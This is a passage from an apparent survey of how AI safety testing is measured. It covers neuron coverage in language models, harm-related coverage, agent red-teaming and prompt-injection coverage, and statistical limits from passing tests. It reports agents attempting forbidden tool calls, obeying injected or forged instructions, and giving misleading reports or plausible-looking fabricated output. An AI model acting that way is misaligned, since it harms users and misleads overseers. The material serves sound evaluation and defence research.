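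Zenan Li and colleagues challenged the whole approach in 2019. According to Cody and colleagues, they argued that dividing neuron outputs into intervals creates a space in which natural inputs are scarce and adversarial ones are abundant. In the 64-neuron layer, for example, MNIST's 70,000 pictures can produce at most 70,000 of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. A tester who wants to cover more patterns has to use altered or artificial pictures, and may learn little about errors on real ones.

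Li's group also reported that, in initial experiments, the coverage of a set of natural inputs did not correlate with how many of them the network misclassified.

Cody and colleagues reply that their rotated digits "clearly falsify" this finding, but they never measured the classifier's neurons. They argue that the comparison is valid because looking at the data is equivalent to looking at the network's input layer. But that layer receives 784 pixel values, while their coverage figures come from four factors that include the correct answer and a region computed by a different network. Their results show that some descriptions of the data can identify harder pictures, but they do not answer Li's objection, which was about activity inside the network.

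### What raises neuron coverage in a language model

Ren and colleagues tested seven measures of neuron coverage on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine".

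Adding the texts that caused errors raised coverage, sometimes by a lot. For Llama-2, a measure that counts neurons whose outputs go outside their usual range rose from 45 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent. Researchers in earlier studies had taken such increases as a sign that coverage responds to errors.

The harmless changes had almost the same effect. In models built like Llama-2, they raised that measure by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 22.1 for the changes that caused errors. Across all measures and model types, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at only 0.32 per cent. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do seem to increase coverage, but by far too little for a tester to rely on. Nearly all the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

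The choice of threshold matters much more. The same 5,000 texts activated 97 per cent of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60 per cent at 0.5 and 37 per cent at 0.75. In BERT they activated every neuron at the lowest threshold, so further tests could not increase coverage. A report of "97 per cent neuron coverage" is therefore as hard to interpret without the threshold as a pairwise coverage figure is without the list of factors.

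Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of texts with sets made largely of altered copies of a few originals. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order. Coverage also usually rose when a set included two categories of text instead of one, and the full ranking was as expected in 30 of 33 cases. This could help a tester who has many unlabelled texts, although one who already knows the categories can count them.

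Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. Starting from 1,000 texts, they repeatedly made small changes and kept the altered texts that increased coverage as starting points for more changes. Among 10,000 new texts, random changes produced 1,589 errors. A search guided by the basic 2017 measure produced 1,604, a difference well within chance. A search guided by three measures combined produced 2,045, or 29 per cent more than random changes. The combined method took an extra 265 seconds, and they don't report how many more errors random changes would have found in that time.

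The study left out DeepCT's measure because the number of combinations grows exponentially with *t*. Testing pairs alone might have been feasible, since one of the measures the study tested also compares every pair of neurons in a layer. It is still unknown whether DeepCT's pairwise coverage tracks errors in language models.

### Harmless prompts and safety tests

The weakness is more serious in safety testing, where a suite is supposed to contain prompts that could draw out harmful answers. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with suites of harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, then added or substituted other prompts. They measured how coverage changed in three open models of about 7 billion parameters each. The neuron figures below are averages over five older measures, and the RACC figures are averages over the six that Wei and colleagues propose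 instead.

| Change to the suite | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add successful attacks | +9.6% | +12.9% | +7.7% | +17.9% |
| Add harmless prompts | +21.6% | +43.3% | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| Replace some harmful prompts with harmless ones | +16.8% | +30.4% | −4.9% | −9.6% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron coverage more than twice as much as successful attacks did. A tester could raise the score by replacing harmful prompts with ordinary requests. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that new inputs raise coverage whether or not they expose errors, since everyday requests look very different from a list of harmful ones.

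The averages hide large differences between the older measures. On ORBench, adding harmless prompts raised two measures based on the most active neurons by more than 80 per cent each, although such prompts should not earn a higher score. Basic neuron coverage rose by less than 0.1 per cent because the original suite had already activated almost every neuron, so this measure could no longer be used to tell suites apart.

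RACC counts only activity related to harm. It first runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for each. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which those states vary most. For a new prompt *x*, the activation along direction *j* is

fⱼ(*x*) = vⱼᵀ(h(*x*) − μ₀),

where h(*x*) is the model's internal state, μ₀ is the average state for the 100 prompts and vⱼ is the direction. One of the six measures is the share of directions that at least one test activates strongly. Another is a form of pairwise coverage, the share of pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together.

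Wei and colleagues tested both approaches by choosing prompts from a pool in which half were harmless or reworded duplicates. After they had selected half the batches, neuron coverage scored 25 per cent for useful prompts on SorryBench and 38 per cent on ORBench. Random selection would score about 50 per cent, better than neuron coverage on both data sets. The combined RACC score reached 70 per cent on SorryBench and 67 per cent on ORBench.

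Harmless prompts can still increase RACC's coverage. Among the ORBench prompts that Wei and colleagues examined, the one that added most to pairwise coverage was a question about how to protect user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, covering 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs (14 per cent).

The 100 prompts used to find the directions also serve as an input model, because they determine what RACC can count. When Wei and colleagues tested suites containing only categories of harm absent from those prompts, the combined score was 25 per cent lower than for suites with matching categories. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It also means that if the directions come from older harmful prompts, a suite aimed at a new kind of harm could score low even if it exposed more failures.

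## Coverage of risk categories and tool workflows in language-model agents

Most people who test the safety of agents list the harms an agent might cause, the techniques an attacker might use or the tools the agent might call, and then report how much of the list their tests covered. Such a list is more explicit than RACC's 100 harmful prompts and serves as an input model, but testers disagree about what it means to cover an item on it.

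### Who writes the list

People usually write the broad risk categories. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the 14 categories of unsafe content that accompany Llama Guard, a safety filter, and tests each in eight languages, for a total of 112 category-language pairs.

A category such as "leak private information" is too broad for one test, so *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide it into specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, based on the agent's list of tools. The model then writes several test cases for each outcome, varying the sequence of tool calls and whether the danger comes from the user or from something the agent reads. *SIRAJ* reports 2 to 2.5 times as much coverage of outcomes and tool sequences as simpler methods. These results can be used to compare methods, but not to calculate the percentage of all possible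 outcomes covered, because nobody knows how many there are.

Counting the items to test from the agent's own code gives a more reliable total. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) did this for ten workflows in which several agents share the work. They found 49 agents, 65 permissions for an agent to use a tool, 248 prohibitions on using one and 41 routes by which one agent can hand work to another. The total of 403 items is the same whichever model writes the tests. But each item is a single agent or a single link, so a suite could cover all 403 and still miss a failure that needs three tool calls in a particular order.

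### Three ways to count a category

Suppose the email agent's tester lists four harms and records how many tests gave the agent a real chance to cause each one:

| Harm | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the wrong firm | 300 | 0 |
| Paying a bill twice | 40 | 3 |
| Revealing bank details | 2 | 0 |
| Giving the owner a false report | 0 | none possible |

The tester could truthfully report three kinds of coverage. The suite *tried* three of the four harms, or 75 per cent. It *produced a failure* for one of the four, or 25 per cent. It also tried one harm, paying the wrong firm, often enough to *bound* its failure rate at about 1 per cent, since an agent that failed 1 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 independent tests. That is also 25 per cent coverage, but it is evidence that the agent rarely causes this harm, whereas the other 25 per cent records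 a failure on a different harm. The two passed tests on bank details provide very little evidence, because an agent that revealed the details half the time would have a one in four chance of passing both.

Even the number of harms tried is easy to get wrong, because input masking can stop the agent before it has a chance to cause the harm. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) addresses this problem for agent skills, which are written instructions that an agent can reuse across tasks. It turns each instruction into a condition and an expected behaviour. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it should use Excel formulas. An instruction counts as covered only if its condition arises during the run and the agent then passes or fails on the expected behaviour. If the agent never adds a calculated value, the instruction stays uncovered, even if the agent completes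 its task.

On the benchmark SkillsBench, five combinations of agent and model covered 39 to 46 per cent of these instructions on average. A language model judged coverage, and its labels matched people's on 89 per cent of a sample. If every mismatch were a covered instruction that the model had labelled as uncovered, the true range would be about 50 to 57 per cent, which would still leave large gaps.

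A harm that tests tried but failed to cause needs its own label. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) present a system that looks for security weaknesses in agents and sorts its hypotheses into confirmed, partial, failed and untested. They don't treat a failed attempt as proof that the agent is secure.

### When higher coverage means a less safe model

Hu and colleagues study red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their coverage measure counts the pairs of category and language that produced many failures:

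coverage = (1/*PL*) Σₚ Σₗ 1[*x*ₚ,ₗ > *N*].

Here *P* is the number of categories and *L* the number of languages. For category *p* in language *l*, *x*ₚ,ₗ is the number of distinct prompts that draw a forbidden answer from the model within a fixed budget. The bracket equals 1 if that number is above *N* and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 10,000 generated prompts and *N* = 1,000, a category-language pair counts as covered if more than one in ten prompts draw a forbidden answer.

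A tester who builds a covering array aims for 100 per cent coverage, but on this measure 100 per cent would mean that the model had given forbidden answers to more than a tenth of the prompts for every pair of category and language. Hu and colleagues point out that a higher figure indicates either a more effective red-teaming method or a less safe model. Suppose a company retrains its model, and coverage falls from 56 of the 112 pairs to 28. If the company used the same method and budget both times, the model has probably become harder to attack in that way. If it also changed the method, the new attacks may be weaker.

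The threshold also means that a model that gave forbidden answers to 9 per cent of the prompts in each of the 112 pairs would have a coverage of zero. A covered pair might have 1,001 successful prompts about much the same thing, so Hu and colleagues separately count the distinct topics among the successes.

When Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested prohibitions, lower coverage was again better. For each of the 248 forbidden links between an agent and a tool, a model had up to five tries at writing a request that might lead the agent to use the tool. The agents attempted the forbidden call in 23 cases, or 9 per cent.

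The other 225 cases are less clear. By the paper's definition, a test covers a prohibition only if the run contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call, because an agent may avoid a tool merely because the request gave it no reason to use it. But the experiment counted only attempted calls, so the 225 may include prohibitions that no request seriously tested.

The tests covered 45 of 65 permitted tools and 31 of 41 permitted handovers (higher is better). All these results come from single runs with one small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Kahani and Bagherzadeh add that even full coverage would not show that a workflow is safe or correct. When they made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes replied with plausible-looking content, and the test still passed.

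### Why the weakest class matters

An attacker can choose whichever technique works best, so a good average result over many techniques offers limited comfort. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, put this as an inequality. They study prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions from an attacker. *C* is the set of all classes of technique, and *S* is the set of classes that the tester tried. *R*_c(*f*) is how well agent *f* withstands the best attacker who uses only class *c*. Then

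min over *c* in *S* of *R*_c(*f*) ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R*_c(*f*).

Every tested class in *S* is also in the full set *C*, so adding the untested classes can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose the email agent withstands 95, 97 and 98 per cent of attacks in three tested classes, but only 40 per cent in a fourth that nobody tried. The tester would report a worst case of 95 per cent, when the true worst case is 40 per cent. The tester covered three-quarters of the classes but can't infer from that fraction how badly the agent performs in the missing one.

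The inequality needs no experimental support, but it also applies to the list itself. *C* can include only classes somebody has thought of, so a tester who tries all of them may still overstate the agent's robustness. Real testers also fall short of the best possible attacker, so the robustness measured for each class is probably too high. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios but withstood an attacker limited to one kind of technique in only 36 per cent, so the general search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

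For accidents, the agent's performance on its worst class of inputs is less decisive. If the email agent handles one rare kind of invoice badly, the owner also needs to know how often such invoices arrive.

In their experiments, Damianakis and Psounis report the share of classes or techniques with at least one successful attack, which is a simpler measure than the worst case. Their list divides six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, their tool succeeded in all six classes and with more than 90 per cent of the techniques, so its coverage depends on the level at which they count. Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so they compare tools at equal sample sizes as a check.

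A tool can also succeed more often while covering less. Damianakis and Psounis cite the ASPIRE experiments of He and colleagues, where a search that concentrated on known weaknesses succeeded in 45.5 per cent of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search for new weaknesses succeeded in 40 per cent and found 81.

### How SafeAudit looks for gaps in a benchmark

Listing harms does not show which sequences of tool calls might lead to them. An agent with 40 tools has 64,000 possible sequences of three calls and about 102 million of five, though most make no sense. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, ask a language model to list some of the plausible ones and use the list to look for gaps in existing safety benchmarks. Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

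1. **List tool workflows.** A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and proposes 25 patterns of tool calls, each with a point where something could go wrong.
2. **Turn them into scenarios.** The model writes 20 test cases for each pattern, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a financial report to go to the "billing head". The contact search finds an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent picks the contractor.
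3. **Turn the benchmark into rules.** For each case in an existing benchmark, a model writes a rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and should prevent the failure. A program repeatedly selects the rule that makes the most remaining cases safe, and a person then removes duplicates. This leaves between 7 and 20 rules for each environment (a set of tools and data, such as a mailbox).
4. **Apply the rules.** The agent runs the new scenarios with a rule added to its instructions. Another model judges the results, and any scenario it judges safe drops out. The rest go on to the next rule.
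5. **Count what remains.** The uncovered rate is the number of scenarios that are still unsafe after the last rule, divided by the number generated.

The idea is that a scenario tests nothing new if the benchmark's own rules already prevent the failure. Rules could also reduce failures by making the agent refuse everything, so Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 25 harmless tasks in each of four environments. The rules lowered the success rate by only about 5 percentage points on average.

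They applied SafeAudit to three benchmarks, with four environments from each. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful uses of tools, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of real-world services. For comparison, they also generated scenarios by asking a model for failures directly and with the method of Zhou and colleagues. Each method produced 500 scenarios per environment, which they ran on three models. Averaging their results gives these uncovered rates:

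| Benchmark | Direct request | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| All three | 13% | 22% | 31% |

On average, SafeAudit's results show more than 20 per cent of unsafe behaviour left uncovered, which is the figure Chen and colleagues give in their summary. Individual results range from 5.6 to 78 per cent, and 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model fall below 20 per cent, including all 12 for AgentHarm.

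### What the uncovered rate measures

SafeAudit gives good evidence that the benchmarks have gaps, because it produces concrete scenarios in which an agent still acts unsafely under rules that prevent unsafe actions in the benchmark's own cases. The percentage is much harder to interpret.

The metric's denominator is the set of generated scenarios, not the set of unsafe situations an agent might meet. In the table, the rate for the same benchmark roughly doubles or triples when SafeAudit replaces a direct request. SafeAudit also prompts the model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, so it selects scenarios that resist the kind of rule the metric applies. If 100 of 500 scenarios stay unsafe, the rate is 20 per cent. Adding 500 scenarios that the rules block would halve it to 10 per cent, although the benchmark would still miss the same 100.

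The rate also depends on the agent. A scenario that the agent would have handled safely without any rules counts as covered, so a safer agent makes the benchmark look more complete. In five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, the rate was 28 to 46 per cent for Qwen3-32B but 7 to 13 per cent for GPT-5. AgentHarm has the lowest rates of the three benchmarks, but it is unlikely to be the most complete, because its four environments contain only 5 to 11 distinct behaviours each. Its rates may be low because the models refused many of its more obviously harmful tasks.

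The choice of models therefore matters. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or inexpensive models from 2024. GPT-5 averaged about 9 per cent, less than half the headline figure of 20 per cent. GPT-5 is no longer current either.

The results also depend on the judge, a small language model with an accuracy of 91.5 per cent. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead, the rate fell from 56 to 46 per cent in the email environment and rose from 38 to 44 per cent in the banking environment. SafeAudit still beat the direct request in all four environments they checked, but its lead in the email environment fell from 25 points to 12.

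The judge's errors can also lower the reported rate, because a single "safe" verdict removes a scenario permanently. If the judge misses 8.5 per cent of unsafe runs, independently each time, a scenario in which the agent always acts unsafely has only a 34 per cent chance (0.915¹²) of remaining after twelve rules. A scenario is also removed if the agent happens to act safely once. The true rate for the scenarios that Chen and colleagues generated could therefore be higher than the reported one. Shuffling the rules also changed the results, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 percentage points.

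Chen and colleagues found that as they increased the number of scenarios from 10 to 100, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. They interpret this as progress towards broader coverage, though they do not claim to measure absolute completeness. But if later scenarios are as difficult as earlier ones, the rate stays about the same even as the search finds more failures. A rising rate suggests that the later scenarios were harder, or that the first few were unrepresentative. After the rate levels off, each new batch still exposes failures as often as before.

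They would have to count distinct kinds of failure to show that the search was running out of new failures. Another of their analyses comes closer to this. It also uses a language model, which classifies each failure by how the error arises, where in the agent's work it occurs and which detail separates the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe scenarios were of a kind that the benchmark lacked.

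### No accepted standard for agents

In their August 2026 review, Huo and colleagues found no accepted standard of adequacy (a criterion for when a suite has tested enough), and none of these measures has become one. Practitioners choose edge cases, sample recorded runs, group similar requests or set an acceptable failure rate, so two projects that both call their testing adequate may have tested in very different ways. Huo and colleagues list a formal measure of adequacy as an open problem and note that it would have to allow for agents that behave differently from run to run. Until one exists, they advise organisations to report which kinds of failure their tests reached as well as the pass rate.

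*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that developers concentrate on checking basic functions and restricting high-risk actions, which gives only partial protection.

Code coverage is still useful for the harness, the conventional software that runs the model's tools, stores its memory and enforces permissions. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured it for ten widely used agents. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a requested tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the developers' tests ran 44 per cent of the lines in this code and 41 per cent of the branches (the alternative paths at each decision). Line coverage ranged from 5 per cent for RD-Agent to 93 per cent for Kimi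 Code.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the same code, the tests caught an average of 34 per cent of them. Their own test generator found 122 real bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. In the email agent, this code should stop a payment of $1,000.01 even if the model requests it. A tester could try every harm on the list without running that code.

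## What passing tests show about the failure rate

The email agent's owner may care more about how often the agent will pay the wrong firm next year than about which harms the tester tried. As long as the tester picked the tests at random from the situations the agent will meet in use, passing them can put an upper limit on that rate, though the limit is often higher than people expect.

### The limit from a clean result

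Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of the messages it handles. A message picked at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* messages picked independently all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, testers rule out every value of *p* for which the coincidence had less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

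*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Passes, with no failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 |

After passing 2,000 tests, the agent could still make 1,500 mistakes in a million uses. It may also fail far less often, or never. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

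The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.15 per cent, a set of tests with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 0.15 per cent, which would also depend on what the tester knew about the agent beforehand.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that refuses them all has an upper limit of 0.57 per cent on its failure rate. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in a thousand would have a 59 per cent chance of refusing all 520. A model that fails half as often would have a 77 per cent chance, so passing the benchmark barely helps to tell the two apart.

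A single failure in the 2,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.24 per cent. To get back to 0.15 per cent after the fault is repaired, the tester would need to run 2,000 new messages without a failure. Rerunning the same messages isn't enough, because the developers designed the repair to make one of them pass.

Companies that report a failure rate of zero often leave out the counts the formula needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers, points out that a reported 0% without a denominator need not mean zero failures. For example, 49 failures in 100,000 runs round to 0.0%. One of the results came from many runs of a single task, and another counted tasks on which the model had thirty attempts each, so neither gives a number of independent tests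 for the formula. Across nine company disclosures, Kaur found exact counts of both failures and tests for only one measure of harm.

### Why a covering array gives no limit

Thirty tests can cover every pair of values in the email agent's input model. If all thirty pass, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, but that bound is not valid here. Suppose 15 per cent of real messages are payment reminders forwarded by a colleague about a supplier whose record is out of date, and the agent sends the payment to a closed account every time. The thirty tests need not include this combination of three values, so they can all pass while the agent fails on at least 15 per cent of real messages.

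The formula assumes that each test is as likely to fail as a real message. That assumption has no basis for an array, because the generator chooses the tests to fit as many pairs as possible into a few rows. For example, the payment tool may be broken in about two-thirds of the array's tests but only 1 per cent of the time in use, so three failures in thirty tests do not imply a 10 per cent failure rate for real messages.

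Kaur argues more generally that when tests don't come from real use, passing results put no limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester adds an assumption that links the tests to that use. However many tests pass, all the failures could lie in a region that the tests almost never reach and that users reach constantly.

Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. On one scale of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

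### Sampling from use, and weighting

The direct remedy is to draw the tests from the operational distribution, which reliability engineers call an operational profile. The tester picks 2,000 messages at random from last year's mail, recreates the supplier records, permissions and memory that went with each one, and runs the agent on the copies. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an operational profile to estimate how often a language model will fail. A failure rate estimated this way applies to the user whose messages the tester sampled, as the title of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests, so a firm with more foreign suppliers would need its own sample.

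If the payment tool breaks 1 per cent of the time, 2,000 random messages include only about 20 with a broken tool. A tester who wants to know more about those cases can divide use into groups, called strata, test some of them more heavily, and correct for this afterwards. If stratum *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of real use and the agent fails *x*ₕ of its *n*ₕ tests there, the estimated overall rate is

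Σ *w*ₕ *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ.

| Stratum | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool working, supplier record current | 95% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.19% |
| Tool working, record outdated or ambiguous | 4% | 500 | 25 | 0.20% |
| Tool broken | 1% | 500 | 100 | 0.20% |

The agent failed 127 of these 2,000 tests, or 6.4 per cent, but its estimated failure rate in use is 0.59 per cent. That estimate depends as much on each stratum's share of use as on the test results. If the tool is actually broken 3 per cent of the time, and the first stratum's share is correspondingly smaller, the estimate rises to almost 1 per cent.

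If every test had passed, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be about three times the largest *w*ₕ/*n*ₕ. Here that is 3 × 0.95/1,000, or just under 0.3 per cent, nearly twice the limit if all 2,000 tests had been allocated in proportion to use. Half the tests went to situations that make up 5 per cent of use, so the tester learns more about broken tools but less about the overall rate.

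Weighting can make a suite based on a covering array usable for estimating the failure rate if the tester uses the array only to decide which strata need tests, then draws messages at random within each stratum. Weighting the array's thirty rows does not work, because untested combinations have no results to weight.

### Related tests and missed failures

Few testers have 2,000 unrelated messages. Many write a few dozen templates and have a language model vary them, so messages from one template tend to pass or fail together. Suppose the 2,000 messages come from 80 templates with 25 versions each. If all versions of a template always had the same result, the tester would have only 80 independent tests, and the limit would be 3.7 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

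The link is usually weaker than that. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of versions per template and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (no link) to 1 (always the same). With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 2,000 tests then count as about 588, and the limit rises to 0.51 per cent. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model in which each template has its own failure rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives about 0.30 per cent for the same figures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) takes another route and derives cautious limits that allow for correlated results from the start.

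Attacks by a skilled person are even more closely related to one another. When an expert makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each one to the result of the last, Kaur counts them all as a single trial.

An imperfect oracle also weakens the limit. If it catches a share *s* of the failures, a clean result limits *s* × *p* instead of *p*, so the tester has to divide the limit by *s*. With *s* = 0.8, 0.15 per cent becomes 0.19 per cent. This correction is small, but the tester has to know *s* for the failures that matter. An oracle that reads only the agent's own report catches none of the double payments that the report omits, so *s* is zero for them and 2,000 passes put no limit on their rate.

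### Running the same input again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026; first appeared December 2025) measured how misleading a single run can be when a model's answers vary. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

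For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5 per cent of the time, three runs matched it 95.1 per cent of the time, and ten runs 97.8 per cent. A single run agreed with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate a single run's agreement, because that run is itself counted in the majority.

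Much of the disagreement concerned borderline requests. A verdict counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. Llama's verdicts were unstable for 89 per cent of the requests about copyright but for none of the 15 about self-harm. The judge also added some variation. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs at temperature 0 for 154 requests, but the judge labelled the five copies inconsistently for nine of those requests.

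Matching the majority verdict is also the wrong goal for a safety test. A model that refuses a request 18 times in 20 and answers it twice would count as refusing, but anyone who keeps asking will soon get an answer. Larsen found at least one full answer for 454 model-request pairs. Among these, the median expected number of tries an attacker would need was two.

Running a test more times reveals rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when it answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each question 10,000 times, with randomness in its choice of words.

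The judge's mistakes may account for part of this increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63 per cent of questions even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But for another model, Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged responses to only 18 per cent of the questions, so its false alarm rate was probably lower than one in 10,000.

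Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question could matter more than repeating it. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28 per cent chance for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewrites of that question.

A tester with a budget of 2,000 runs could run 20 messages 100 times each, which would measure those messages' failure rates well. But even if all 20 pass, the upper limit on the share of all messages that always make the agent fail is 13.9 per cent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same limit for an AI evaluator that wrongly accepted none of 20 components, and warns that the limit does not apply to unseen kinds of component.

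To estimate the overall failure rate, running 2,000 different messages once each is a better use of the budget than running fewer messages repeatedly. Repeated runs are useful for finding out which messages are risky, or when a new message costs much more than another run. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated runs as independent trials, but warns that shared server conditions could correlate their outcomes and make the results look more certain than they are.

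### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The zero-failure formula requires about 30 million passes to support an upper limit of one in 10 million on the failure rate. Several newer methods estimate such low rates from far fewer runs, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing observations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that some queries come closer to causing a failure than others, even if none of them has caused one yet. Their method has five steps:

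1. Sample a set of queries, say 1,000, from the distribution expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate *p*, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

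The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. In their method, this means the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest email in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a wrong payment, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The tenfold increase in emails multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent should be about −2.67 for the riskiest email in 10,000, which is a 0.2 per cent chance, and about −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a 1.7 per cent chance.

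The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of the tested output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Most of the tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could read directly from the model. Estimating the probability of an ordinary failure in step 2 takes many runs of every query.

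The method fails if real use contains a kind of query that the sample lacks. Suppose one email in 50,000 contains a forged court order, and the agent always obeys it. A sample of 1,000 emails has a 98 per cent chance of containing none, and nothing in the ten riskiest ordinary emails would show that forged orders exist. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

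### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling tests failure-prone inputs more often and then corrects for the imbalance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 versions of each problem. The original distribution, *P*, makes every version equally likely. The researchers then build a second distribution, *Q*:

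1. Sample some versions, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that are common among the wrong ones.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, sampling from the updated distribution each time.
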